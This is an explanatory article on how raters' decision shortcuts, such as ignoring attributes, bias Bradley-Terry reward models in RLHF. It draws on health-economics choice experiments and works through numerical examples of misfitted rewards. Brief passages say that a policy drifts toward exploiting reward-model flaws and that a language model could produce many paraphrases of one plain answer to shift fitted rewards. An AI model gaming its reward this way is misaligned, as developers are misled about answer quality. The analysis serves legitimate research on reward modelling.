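# How raters' decision shortcuts bias reward models fitted with the Bradley-Terry model

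## What does a logit reward model assume about the people who choose?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers fit a reward model to many such picks. This model takes a prompt and a response and gives the response a numerical score. Further training then pushes the language model towards responses with high scores.

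Developers usually convert raters' picks into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In this model, the log-odds of choosing A over B equal A's score minus B's. Economists call the same formula a binary logit. Health economists have fitted it and related models to choices between treatments since the 1990s, and have documented people who ignore some of the information in front of them, people who decide on a single feature, and people who choose much more consistently than others. None of these behaviors fits the formula well. If raters of AI responses behave the same way, developers may be misinterpreting the scores from a standard fit.

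### From picks to a reward

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes three basic steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human comparisons and fit the reward model to them. Finally, they run a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples new responses, scores them with the reward model and makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

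Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. The prompt asked who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that it is wise to check a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer, probably because it was right. But it was also longer and more cautious, and we can't tell from the choice alone which of these attributes (features on which the options differ) mattered to the rater.

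Developers usually build the reward model by replacing a language model's last layer with one that outputs a single number. Liu and colleagues point out that if this number is a weighted sum of the network's internal features, fitting it amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. A LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters has 4,096 such features.

Developers then look for the policy π (the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses) that maximises

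average score − τ × KL(π, π_ref)

Here π_ref is the model before this stage, KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one, and τ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Without the penalty, the policy tends to drift into responses that exploit flaws in the reward model. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, trains the language model directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it uses the same choice model.

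### Where the logit comes from

The standard derivation starts from random utility, the idea that a chooser perceives each option's value with some random error. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, set it out for this case. Suppose the utility that a rater perceives in response A is

U(A) = r(A) + ε(A)

where r(A) is the score and ε(A) is noise, with a fresh and independent draw for every response. The noise follows a standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right, which puts a draw below x with probability exp(−e^(−x)).

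The rater picks A when U(A) is larger than U(B). Write d for the score gap r(A) − r(B). The rater then picks A whenever ε(B) is smaller than ε(A) + d. For a given ε(A), that has probability exp(−e^(−ε(A)−d)). Averaging over all values of ε(A), with the substitution u = e^(−ε(A)), leaves an easy integral:

P(A over B) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−u(1 + e^(−d))) du = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

So a gap of 0 means a 50% chance of choosing A, a gap of 1 means 73%, a gap of 2 means 88% and a gap of 3 means 95%. The noise in human choices need not be Gumbel. Normal noise gives a slightly different curve, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024), people favour the logistic version for its empirical fit and mathematical convenience.

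Fitting means choosing the score function that makes the observed picks as probable as possible, or equivalently minimising the average of

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.69 when the model gives both responses the same score. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. This large penalty for confident mistakes keeps the gap between scores small when raters disagree.

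No amount of comparison data can determine the zero point or the unit of the scores. The zero point is arbitrary because adding 100 to every score changes no gap and hence no probability. The arbitrary unit matters more. If the noise is b times as large as standard Gumbel noise, the choice probability becomes sigmoid((r(A) − r(B))/b), so the comparisons determine only the ratio of the score gap to b. A true gap of 2 with noise of size 2 gives A the same 73% chance of being chosen as a true gap of 1 with noise of size 1. The fitted score therefore measures value in units of the raters' noise, and a response that careful raters find slightly better can get the same fitted advantage as one that careless raters find much better.

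That unit also affects training, because the policy that maximises the penalised objective gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref × exp(r/τ). Doubling every score therefore has the same effect as halving τ.

### What the formula takes for granted

The derivation went quickly, and it used several assumptions about raters that deserve a closer look.

A logit reward model assumes that everyone shares one score function. In Sun and colleagues' account, each response has one true utility, to which each rater adds a personal bias. The rater picks the response with the larger total, and the differences between biases are independent draws from a logistic distribution. The model therefore treats disagreement between people as noise. But a rater who likes short answers will like them again on the next task, so that rater's biases are not independent draws. Fitting one score function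 to many raters' choices as if they were one person is called pooling, and it is the default.

The model also assumes that the noise is equally large for all raters and tasks. Economists distinguish a person's tastes, which are the relative weights they give each attribute, from their scale, which multiplies all the weights. A higher scale makes choices less random. The basic logit has one scale for the whole dataset, regardless of how tired the rater is or how long the responses are.

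The model also assumes that log-odds are additive. If the log-odds for A over B are r(A) − r(B), and those for B over C are r(B) − r(C), then the log-odds for A over C must be their sum. For example, if raters choose A over B 73% of the time (log-odds of 1) and B over C 88% of the time (log-odds of 2), the model requires them to choose A over C 95% of the time, not just more than half the time. Suppose that no probability is exactly 0 or 1 and that comparisons link all the responses. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that scores that reproduce the choice probabilities then exist if and only if the log-odds are additive in this sense, meaning that they sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons.

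Finally, raters trade attributes off smoothly. In the simplest version the score is a weighted sum, for example

r = w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × brevity + w₃ × politeness

and a loss of accuracy always has a price in brevity at which the rater would be indifferent. Strictly speaking this belongs to the score function and not to Bradley-Terry itself, and a neural network can bend the weighted sum into almost any shape. What it cannot do, under the usual loss, is let a response's score depend on the response beside it. A rater who looks at politeness only when the two answers are equally accurate is using exactly that kind of rule.

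### The same model in a health survey

A discrete choice experiment is a survey in which people repeatedly choose between options that differ in a fixed list of attributes. It is the most common way to quantify preferences in health research. *The Evolving Landscape of Discrete Choice Experiments in Health Economics* (Nouwens, Marceta and colleagues, 2025) counted 1,279 such studies in health published from 2018 to 2023.

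One example comes from Germany, where Brinkmann, Krüger and colleagues (2026), in *The role of sigmoidoscopy in colorectal cancer screening*, wanted to know whether people would take up an additional kind of bowel examination. They posted a questionnaire to insured people aged 50, 55 and 60 in Lower Saxony. Each respondent (the word for someone who answers a choice survey, as opposed to a rater of AI responses) saw pairs of unnamed procedures such as this one and had to pick one of the two:

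| | Procedure A | Procedure B |
|---|---|---|
| Develop bowel cancer | 8 in 1,000 | 10 in 1,000 |
| Die from bowel cancer | 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Complications | 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
| Preparation | None | Enema |
| Help needed to get home | Occasionally | Almost always |
| Follow-up after a positive result | 0 in 1,000 | 340 in 1,000 |

Procedure A is better, or at least less trouble, on every row except deaths. Someone who picks B may have weighed all six rows and found that one death in a thousand outweighs the rest, or they may have stopped reading after the second row, and we can't tell from the answer which they did.

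The researchers analysed the choices with a logit in which an option's value V is the sum of the weights of its attribute levels, and the probability of choosing it is proportional to exp(μV). The factor μ is the scale. With two options this is Bradley-Terry under another name. (They let the weights vary between people, which makes it a mixed logit.)

The two methods share a formula, but their data are very different. The German team chose six attributes with three levels each and used an experimental plan with 32 choice sets to determine which levels appeared together, so they know everything that differed between A and B. Two AI responses come with no such list. Their attributes are embedded in free text and tend to occur together. For example, the correct answer about South Africa was also the long one.

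Health researchers also know who made each choice. *Discrete Choice Experiments in Health Economics* (Soekhai, de Bekker-Grob and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 301 studies and found a median of five attributes and 12 choices per person, with two options per task in 83% of the studies. A newer review of 50 HIV studies, *Stated Choice Methods in Long-Acting and Extended-Release HIV Technologies*, reports the same two medians. Twelve choices are few, but they show whether a person keeps deciding on the same attribute. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes the typical preference dataset as a list of triplets, each made up of a prompt, the preferred response and the other response. Nothing in a triplet identifies the rater. If 60% of the picks go to one kind of answer, the triplets cannot show whether every rater wavers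 or 60% of raters always want it and 40% never do.

Researchers who control the attributes can also check whether respondents choose the better option. The German study added a ninth task in which one procedure was worse than the other on all six attributes. Of 1,142 respondents, 476 (41.7%) chose the worse one. The reasons were unclear, and the later analysis excluded these respondents. A simple logit fitted to all the answers to that task alone would put the better procedure only 0.34 logits ahead, close to indifference, even though it was better on every attribute. That gap does not measure how much the difference matters to people.

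The two fields also use the fit for different purposes. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) contrasts an "inference culture" in economics, which aims to understand the world, with a "control culture" in reinforcement learning, which aims to act in it. Health economists typically want to estimate trade-offs. In *Benefit-Risk Trade-offs and Patient Preferences for Therapy Selection in Ulcerative Colitis*, Gisbert, Schreiber and colleagues (2024) asked 631 patients to choose between treatments and estimated the maximum risk of blood clots, serious infections and cancer that the patients would accept for a better chance of remission.

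A trade-off of this kind is a ratio of weights, so the scale of the noise cancels out. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each percentage point of remission adds 0.04 to the score and each percentage point of infection risk subtracts 0.8. Then 20 more points of remission offset 1 more point of risk. Noisier respondents would halve both weights, for example, and the trade-off would stay the same. In RLHF the scale doesn't cancel, because the score itself is maximised, and optimisation pushes towards whatever responses the score overrates. Lambert accordingly calls reward models proxy objectives.

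### What a wrong model converges to

When an assumption fails, the fitting procedure still returns scores without any warning, and those scores converge as more data is added. Pukdee and colleagues show that the fit converges to the Bradley-Terry model whose probabilities are closest to the true ones, as measured by average Kullback-Leibler divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The scores therefore depend partly on the raters and partly on whoever decided which pairs to show them.

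This can make the model rank responses in the wrong order, as well as making their scores less accurate. Xing constructs an example with three responses whose true values are A = 2, B = 1 and C = 0. The difference between B and C is easy to notice, while A's advantages are hard to see. At one setting of the example, raters choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time. The majority prefers the better response in every pair. But the log-odds are 0.4, 0.4 and 2, and additivity would require 2.4 for A over C, so no set of scores fits all three exactly. If the three pairs appear equally often, the best fit (with C at zero) puts A at 0.98 and B at 1.11, so the model ranks B first even though A is better.

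If the raters choose exactly as before but see the A–B pair three times as often as each of the other pairs, the best fit becomes 1.14 for A and 0.95 for B, and the ranking is correct again. Collecting ten times as many comparisons in the original proportions would only have made the wrong ranking more certain.

Xing also shows that some departures from the model leave the ranking intact. If limited attention weakens every comparison by the same factor, the scores shrink by that factor but keep the same ranking. Even a perfect fit does not rule out bias, because if raters consistently prefer a familiar format, Bradley-Terry can represent that preference without error as part of the score.

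### The case for Bradley-Terry

The Bradley-Terry model is still a reasonable choice. It is easy to fit, has long been used to rank sports teams and chatbots, and has helped developers train large, successful systems. Lambert calls it a useful approximation that often works well in RLHF, which seems fair so far. When choice probabilities have the Bradley-Terry form and the score function is flexible enough, minimizing the usual loss recovers those probabilities for the pairs in the data.

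Pukdee and colleagues prove that the logit form holds whenever the winning and losing responses to a prompt are independent draws from two separate distributions. A developer can meet this condition with synthetic data by pairing the outputs of a "good" generator with those of a "bad" one, but nobody can arrange it with human raters, because they decide the winner after seeing both responses.

Sun and colleagues (2024) defend using the Bradley-Terry model for reward modelling, even though the data contain few comparisons per response. Estimating a separate score for each of N items takes at least on the order of N log N random comparisons. Chatbot rankings have plenty; one covered 130 models with more than 1.7 million votes. In reward modelling, each response typically appears in only one comparison, which makes N/2 comparisons for N responses. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model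 predicts scores from features of the text instead of estimating each one separately, so what it learns from one pair carries over to others. They prove that a neural network trained this way converges to the true choice probabilities if the true reward is smooth enough and the training gets close enough to the optimum.

They add that developers rarely need the exact scores. The right order is enough to pick the best of several responses, so any increasing transformation of the true reward would do. This weaker requirement is sensible, but training with a KL penalty also uses the size of the gaps between scores. For Xing's three responses, the fitted scores get even the order wrong when the pairs appear equally often. The convergence proof assumes that choice probabilities have the logit form. It shows that a correct model can still converge with sparse data, but leaves open whether raters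 choose in the way that would make the model correct.

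## How often do health survey respondents ignore attributes, and is it a shortcut or a preference?

Someone who stops reading the bowel cancer questionnaire after the row on deaths is ignoring the four attributes below it. Economists call this attribute non-attendance, which means choosing without taking an attribute into account. Published estimates of how common it is vary widely. Lagarde (2012), in *Investigating attribute non-attendance and its consequences in choice experiments*, estimated that fewer than 3% of healthcare providers in a Ghanaian survey considered every attribute, and that most considered only one or two. Genie, Ryan and Krucien (2023), in *Keeping an eye on cost*, tracked the eye movements of 51 people as they answered a survey about doctor's appointments, and found that they skipped 5.9% of the attributes on their screens.

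People may ignore an attribute to save effort, or because it doesn't matter to them. A logit can represent indifference correctly with a weight of zero. But a patient who skips the row on complications to finish the questionnaire sooner may care a great deal about complications, and a weight of zero would misrepresent that patient. The choices can look identical in both cases, so it is much harder to establish why people ignore an attribute than to establish that they do.

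### Asking people, and watching their eyes

The easiest way to measure how often respondents ignore attributes is to ask them, and researchers call what they report stated non-attendance. Hole, Kolstad and Gyrd-Hansen (2013), in *Inferred vs stated attribute non-attendance in choice experiments*, asked 571 Norwegian doctors to make 12 choices, each between two medicines for a fictional 50-year-old with a newly diagnosed chronic condition. The medicines differed in five attributes. Afterwards, 9% of the doctors said they had ignored effectiveness, 16% the patient's preference, 23% total cost, 25% the cost to the patient and 26% their own experience with the drug.

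Some of these reports don't match the choices. A quarter of the doctors said they had ignored the cost to the patient, but a model fitted to their choices put the share at about 1%. Hole and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have wanted to signal that this cost was not their main concern. The self-reports are still informative. In the most detailed version of the model, doctors who said they had ignored total cost had a 50% probability of having done so, compared with 3% for the others. Setting their cost weights to zero would therefore be wrong for about half of them. Asking after every task would identify people who change their approach partway through, but the question might change how they choose.

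Eye tracking measures visual non-attendance without relying on respondents' memory or candour. Non-attendance usually means that a respondent's gaze never rests on an attribute during a task. Genie and colleagues gave each person 12 choices between appointments with a British general practitioner, described by five attributes, and counted an attribute as seen if the person's gaze rested on it for at least 50 milliseconds. British patients don't pay for these appointments, so the researchers wondered whether people would ignore the price. Respondents did skip it more than any other attribute, but only in 8% of tasks, and two people accounted for nearly half of those cases. The attributes people skipped only weakly matched those they later said they had ignored.

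Eye tracking is likely to understate how often an attribute plays no part in a choice. Someone can read a price, decide that it makes no difference and choose on other grounds, and the eye tracker will still record attention. Selivanova and Krabbe (2018), in *Eye tracking to explore attendance in health-state descriptions*, found no overlooked attributes among 10 people who compared seven pairs of health states, although some attributes got much less attention than others.

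Part of that attention depends on the layout. In *The eyes have it*, Ryan, Krucien and Hermens (2018) tracked the eye movements of 58 current and former students choosing between lifestyle programmes with seven attributes. About half of the participants saw the rows in reverse order. Participants looked at the top two rows for 30% longer than the middle ones, and at the bottom two for 16% less time. A preference for avoiding diabetes should not depend on which row it is in, so this looks more like a reading habit than a preference. But the researchers measured how long people looked, and people do not necessarily give less weight to attributes they look at for less time.

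*Lost in the crowd?* (Spinks and Mortimer, 2016) varied the number of attributes people saw. Its 32 participants, all university staff or PhD students, each made eight choices between a conventional medicine, a complementary one and neither, with three to eight attributes shown. Of everything the researchers measured, the number of attributes shown best predicted how many people skipped. This suggests people were saving effort, but part of the effect may be arithmetic, because someone who always skips the same share of rows will skip more rows in a longer table. Most participants also didn't read the information the same way in every task.

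All four eye-tracking studies were small and recruited heavily from universities. People who know a camera is following their eyes may also read more carefully than they would at home, although Genie and colleagues doubt this affected their results.

### Inferring it from choices

Researchers can also work from the choices alone, which gives inferred non-attendance. The standard tool is the equality-constrained latent class model. It puts a switch δ, equal to 1 or 0, in front of the weight β of every attribute, so that an option's value is

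V = δ₁β₁x₁ + δ₂β₂x₂ + … + δ_Kβ_Kx_K

where the x's are the attribute levels. Each setting of the switches is one attendance pattern and defines one latent class, an unobserved type of respondent. With K attributes there are 2^K patterns, from considering everything to ignoring everything and choosing at random. "Equality-constrained" means that all respondents who consider an attribute give it the same weight, whatever else they ignore. If π_c is the share of people with pattern c, the probability of one person's whole series of T choices is

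Σ_c π_c × P(choice 1 | c) × P(choice 2 | c) × … × P(choice T | c)

Each P is a standard logit probability with the ignored weights set to zero. Researchers estimate the class shares together with the weights, using each respondent's repeated choices. For example, someone who picks the more expensive option in about half of 12 tasks, however large the price difference, probably belongs to a class that ignores price. The rate of non-attendance to price is the total share of all classes that ignore it.

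The shares must add up to 1, so with K attributes there are 2^K − 1 of them to estimate. That is 31 for five attributes and 1,023 for ten, far too many for most surveys, so researchers often leave some patterns out. Lagarde, as quoted on the blog *Healthcare Economist*, starts with full attendance and the patterns in which people ignore a single attribute, drops those with an estimated share of zero, and then tries new patterns.

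Arne Risa Hole's endogenous attribute attendance model needs only K attendance parameters. Each attribute has its own probability of attendance,

a_k = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ_k))

and multiplying these probabilities gives the share of each pattern. If people consider three attributes with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, then 43% consider all three (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6) and 29% ignore only the last one (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4).

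This multiplication is correct only if people ignore attributes independently, which is doubtful, because a respondent in a hurry will probably skip several. If 30% of people ignore both of two attributes and everyone else considers both, multiplying would imply that only 9% ignore both. Hole and colleagues accept the assumption because estimation is impractical without it, especially when tastes vary between people. Both models also assume that each person ignores the same attributes throughout the survey, which is hard to reconcile with what Spinks and Mortimer observed.

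### Weak tastes look like ignored attributes

The equality constraint causes a more serious problem. In a made-up example, nobody ignores salary, but half of the respondents give a better-paid job a weight of 2 and the other half give it a weight of 0.4. If two jobs differ only in salary, the first group chooses the better-paid one 88% of the time and the second group 60%. Each person answers two such tasks.

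An equality-constrained model, which gives one group a shared weight and another a weight of zero, fits these choices perfectly by estimating that 26% of people ignore salary and the other 74% give it a weight of 1.5. A good fit therefore does not rule out this error. More tasks per person would make the error worse. People with weak tastes would become easier to tell apart from the rest, and since 60% is closer to a coin toss than to 88%, the estimated share of non-attenders would rise towards 50%.

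The obvious remedy is to let weights vary among the people who do consider an attribute. *Discrete choice analysis of health worker job preferences in Ethiopia* (Arora, Quaife and colleagues, 2022) did this with 404 health workers, half of them health extension workers, who provide basic care in their communities. Each worker saw seven pairs of jobs with six attributes and could also choose to stay in their current job. *Attribute nonattendance in COVID‐19 vaccine choice* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) made a similar comparison with 1,576 Chinese adults, who each made four choices involving four vaccine attributes. The table gives some of the estimated non-attendance rates from these two surveys and from the Norwegian doctors.

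| Survey | Attribute | Same weights for all who attend | Weights vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues (extension workers) | Salary | 100% | 0% |
| | Facility quality | 70% | 0% |
| | Workload | 83% | 68% |
| Hole and colleagues | Total cost | 37% | 8% |
| | Doctor's experience | 27% | 3% |
| | Patient's preference | 25% | 20% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Protection period | 43% | 7% |
| | Price | 73% | 64% |

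Every rate in the table fell, several to nearly zero. For salary in Ethiopia, the estimated share of extension workers ignoring pay fell from 100% in the simpler model to 0% in the more flexible one. Neither result reliably shows how much these workers care about money, because they appeared to prefer a below-average salary to an average one. Arora and colleagues suspect that people read quickly and mistook "20% below average" for "20% above average". In the flexible model, the median weight on an above-average salary, compared with a below-average one, is only 0.02, enough to raise the probability of choosing an option from 50% to 50.5%. A respondent with that weight counts as attending to salary, even though it barely affects their choices.

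Workload is the only attribute that many extension workers still seem to have ignored, but the 68% estimate is very imprecise, with a rough 95% interval of 23% to 94%.

In the Ethiopian data, most of what had looked like ignoring attributes was probably variation in taste. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) measures a model's fit with a penalty for extra parameters, and lower is better. For extension workers, the model with non-attendance and fixed weights scored 2,621, while a mixed logit, which lets tastes vary, scored 2,513 without non-attendance. Combining the two features lowered the score only slightly further, to 2,507. For the other health workers, the mixed logit without non-attendance had the best BIC, although other measures of fit favoured the combined model.

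The high rate for price in the Chinese survey is harder to dismiss, but it may still be an overestimate. Xiao and colleagues allowed for four groups with different tastes, but one group contained 80% of the respondents. Everyone in that group who considered price had to share a single price weight, so people who cared about price only a little could still be classified as ignoring it. Each person also made only four choices, which is little data for distinguishing 16 possible patterns.

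### Do experienced respondents ignore less?

Better models can at least partly separate weak preferences from zero weights, but a zero weight can still mean either that the respondent took a shortcut or that they don't care about the attribute. In *Decision heuristic or preference?*, Heidenreich, Watson and colleagues (2018) tried to find out which by comparing people with different amounts of experience.

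Heidenreich and colleagues used a survey of managers in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) about outside help with poorly performing clinicians. Of 1,875 managers, 451 replied. Each made 11 choices between two support packages and no package. The packages differed in advice, facilitation (such as mediation), behavioural assessment, clinical assessment and cost. Among those who replied, 330 had contacted the national service that offered such help, 113 had not, and 8 didn't answer that question. Heidenreich and colleagues reasoned that experience makes the choices easier, so if people ignore attributes to save effort, experienced managers should ignore fewer of them.

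Experienced managers seemed to ignore more attributes than the others did. In an equality-constrained latent class model, an estimated 4.95% of experienced managers considered every attribute, compared with 16.91% of the others. Heidenreich and colleagues concluded that the difference between the groups reflects preferences.

The headline comparison is weak evidence by itself. The 95% intervals run from −1.6% to 11.5% and from 5.1% to 28.7%, so they overlap, and the first includes impossible values. The rates for individual attributes are more persuasive:

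| Attribute | Experienced managers who ignored it | Other managers who ignored it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | 37% | 12% |
| Facilitation | 52% | 30% |
| Clinical assessment | 34% | 35% |
| Behavioural assessment | 72% | 49% |
| Cost | 50% | 41% |

The groups' intervals for advice don't overlap, nor do those for facilitation, though the gap is small. Experienced managers were most likely to have used these two services. Clinical assessments were rare, and the groups hardly differ on them. (The intervals for behavioural assessment, which the service did not yet offer, are too wide to be informative.) One would expect this pattern if some managers had tried the advice and found it useless. In discussion groups before the survey, the researchers counted 47 statements that a service was of no value to the speaker. One manager explained, "We would just deal with that internally."

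Heidenreich and colleagues list several reasons for caution. Experience might not reduce effort in the way they assume, for instance if managers have already settled into a routine, though they consider this unlikely because serious concerns about clinicians are rare. But a manager who has learned that "we never need advice" has both a preference and a quick way through the questionnaire, so the two explanations may not exclude each other. Experience could also be correlated with cognitive ability, though the managers were a fairly uniform, well-educated group. Finally, the discussion groups show that some managers saw no value in a service, but they weren't designed to study decision rules and don't show that managers who ignored the service in the survey did so for that reason.

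The caveat about tastes seems the most serious. Within each group, the model used the same weight for everyone who considered an attribute, and the Ethiopian and Norwegian results suggest that this can inflate estimates of non-attendance several times over. Many of the 37% classed as ignoring advice may just have cared about it less than their colleagues did. If so, the result would support the view that preferences explain the difference, but it would no longer be a finding about non-attendance.

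The comparison also explains only the gap between the groups. The 30% of inexperienced managers who ignored facilitation could all have been saving effort. Half of the experienced managers ignored cost, and it's hard to believe they were all indifferent to spending NHS money. Heidenreich and colleagues mention protest and disbelief as other possible reasons for ignoring it. The study is a good argument against treating every ignored attribute as a shortcut, but it doesn't establish that most ignored attributes reflect preferences.

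They also calculated how much the interpretation matters for willingness to pay. If s is the share of people who ignore an attribute, the two versions are

shortcut: β_k / (−β_cost)

preference: (1 − s_k)β_k / (−(1 − s_cost)β_cost)

The shortcut interpretation assumes that people who ignored an attribute value it as much as everyone else, while the preference interpretation assumes they don't value it at all. For experienced managers, full advice is worth £52 under the first assumption and £65 under the second, because more of them ignored cost than advice. The value of behavioural assessment, which 72% ignored, falls from £35 to £19.

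For four hypothetical packages, the average value across both groups was 1.08 to 1.30 times as high under the shortcut version as under the preference version. The shortcut version gives higher values only because the researchers subtract from each package the value of managers' reluctance to bring in the service at all. For experienced managers, this amount doubles from £30 to £61 under the preference version, because the formula assumes that half ignored cost but nobody ignored the reluctance term. Without the subtraction, all four packages would be worth more under the preference version, in both groups. The factor of 1.08 to 1.30 therefore depends on these packages and this way of handling reluctance, and there is no reason to expect it elsewhere.

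### Interpreting the rates

Published figures disagree partly because they measure different things. Genie and colleagues' 5.9% is the share of attributes skipped, counted separately for each task. If respondents skipped each of five attributes independently at that rate, they would skip at least one in 26% of tasks. Lagarde's 3% is the share of people who considered every attribute, which falls quickly as attributes are added. If people ignored each of six attributes independently with a probability of 10%, only 53% would consider all six, and fewer than 3% would if the probability were 45%.

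Comparisons within one survey and one model are safer than comparisons between surveys. For example, it's reasonable to conclude that the Ethiopian extension workers were more likely to ignore workload than management style, and to check whether workload was described clearly. But it would be a mistake to treat 68% as the general rate at which people ignore attributes. Hole and colleagues suspect that their rates were low because doctors choose between medicines every day, and patients might behave differently.

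These rates don't show why respondents ignored attributes. Heidenreich and colleagues cite a survey by Alemu and colleagues (2013) that asked German tourists why they had ignored attributes of Danish fishing sites. Depending on the attribute, between 13% and 84% of those who ignored it said they found it unimportant. Self-reports may be unreliable, but the wide range suggests that one explanation may not fit every attribute.

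A high rate of non-attendance also doesn't have to mean that the standard model predicts badly. Hardly anyone in Lagarde's survey considered every attribute, yet her model with non-attendance predicted the same choice probabilities as a standard one, although some weights and willingness-to-pay estimates changed. In the Norwegian survey, how much the estimates changed depended on the attribute. Across six models, the extra public spending that doctors would accept for a medicine they had good experience with stayed between 19,000 and 21,000 kroner a year, while for a medicine the patient preferred it ranged from 36,000 to 56,000.

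## What do ignored attributes do to a fitted reward?

Suppose raters compare answers that differ only in accuracy and polish. Accuracy adds 2 points to an answer's score and polish adds 1. Every rater chooses with standard logit noise, but 40% of them never check the facts, so they give accuracy a weight of zero. (These numbers are made up. In health surveys, estimates of the share of respondents who ignore an attribute range from almost none to most, depending on the attribute and the model.) The Bradley-Terry model fits each rater's choices perfectly but not the pooled choices.

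### An average of logits is not a logit

A developer who pools the picks observes only the average of the raters' choice probabilities. If a share π_c of raters has weights β_c, and x_A and x_B list the attributes of the two answers, that average is

P(A over B) = Σ_c π_c × sigmoid(β_c · (x_A − x_B))

Unlike a latent class model, it makes no use of each person's series of choices, which pooled data don't preserve. With the numbers above, the formula becomes

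P(A over B) = 0.6 × sigmoid(2a + p) + 0.4 × sigmoid(p)

where a is A's lead in accuracy and p is its lead in polish. Take three answers: one is accurate but unpolished, one is polished but inaccurate, and a plain one is neither. The table gives the probability that raters choose the first answer in each pair.

| Pair | Raters who check facts | Raters who don't | All raters | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
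| Accurate or plain | 88.1% | 50.0% | 72.8% | 0.99 |
| Polished or plain | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 1.00 |
| Accurate or polished | 73.1% | 26.9% | 54.6% | 0.19 |

To match the comparisons with the plain answer, the accurate answer must score 0.99 above it and the polished answer 1.00 above. The accurate answer would then score 0.01 below the polished one and win 49.7% of their comparisons. It actually wins 54.6%, so no set of scores fits all three pairs. A larger neural network wouldn't help, because it would still give each answer a single score.

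The mismatch comes from the curve of the sigmoid. The average accuracy weight among these raters is 1.2, which would correspond to a 77% chance of choosing the accurate answer over the plain one, but averaging the raters' probabilities instead of their weights gives 72.8%. Raters who don't check facts also cap the accurate answer's win rate at 80%, a log-odds of 1.39, however serious the plain answer's errors are. Polish has no such cap because every rater notices it.

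If the three pairs appear equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit gives accuracy a weight of 1.06 and polish a weight of 0.93. Their ratio is 1.14 instead of 2. The fit spreads the contradiction of about 0.2 logits over all three pairs, so the weight of polish is wrong too, even though no rater ignored polish.

A developer would have trouble noticing this, because the fitted model predicts 74.3%, 71.7% and 53.2% for the three pairs, each within 1.5 percentage points of the truth. Even a developer who knew exactly which attributes to test would need roughly 4,000 comparisons to have an even chance of rejecting the model at the 5% significance level.

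*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Its examples include a rater's identity, income and lapses of rationality. The definition also covers whether a rater checked the facts. The pooled probabilities are the same whether 40% of raters always ignore accuracy or every rater ignores it in 40% of tasks, so lapses don't cancel out just because they are random. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers the possibility that changes in a rater's state during the work systematically distort the labels, and that the distortion persists through later training.

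### The mix of pairs changes the answer

The fitted ratio depends on how common each pair is in the data. It is 1.14 when the three pairs are equally common. If raters never see the accurate answer next to the polished one, the ratio is 0.99. If that pair makes up 80% of the data and the other two make up 10% each, it is 1.19. No mix of these pairs raises it above 1.23.

More comparisons from the same raters don't help either, because the observed frequencies only get closer to 72.8%, 73.1% and 54.6%, and a model fitted to those probabilities doesn't recover a weight of 2.

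In a common special case, developers draw both responses in a pair independently from the same pool of candidates, have unlimited data and can give every response any score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Bradley-Terry fit then ranks responses by their Borda score, which is the average probability of beating a randomly drawn candidate. A response's rank therefore depends on what else is in the pool.

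If the share of raters who ignore accuracy rises from 40% to 45%, for example, the accurate answer still beats the polished one in 52.3% of choices. But it beats the plain answer only 70.9% of the time, while the polished answer beats the plain one 73.1% of the time. If accurate and polished answers are equally common in the pool, the polished answer gets the higher reward once plain answers make up more than about 52% of candidates. A language model could push plain answers above that share by producing many paraphrases of one plain answer, even if the raters stay the same. Halpern and colleagues describe this sensitivity to near-duplicates as a general weakness of the method. They report that giving less weight to responses that have many similar ones in the pool can remove it, provided someone first decides which responses count as similar.

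Some developers choose which responses to compare, for instance by pairing the best of several with a random one or with the worst. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) shows that the two designs minimise the same kind of loss and differ only in how often each pair appears. When the model is wrong, that difference is enough to change the fitted reward.

With direct preference optimisation, the size of the error also depends on how often each pair of responses is compared. In a synthetic experiment in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025), three responses had true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the policy had only one adjustable parameter. With 10 comparisons of each pair, training gave the best response a probability of 48%. With 50 comparisons of the two worse responses and 5 of each other pair, the best response got only 21% and became the least likely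 of the three. The error in this experiment came from an overly simple policy rather than from inattentive raters.

### When can one score represent the pool?

The unrounded log-odds from the table sum to 0.987 − 1.000 − 0.185 = −0.198 around the cycle from accurate to plain to polished and back to accurate. A single set of scores would require a sum of zero.

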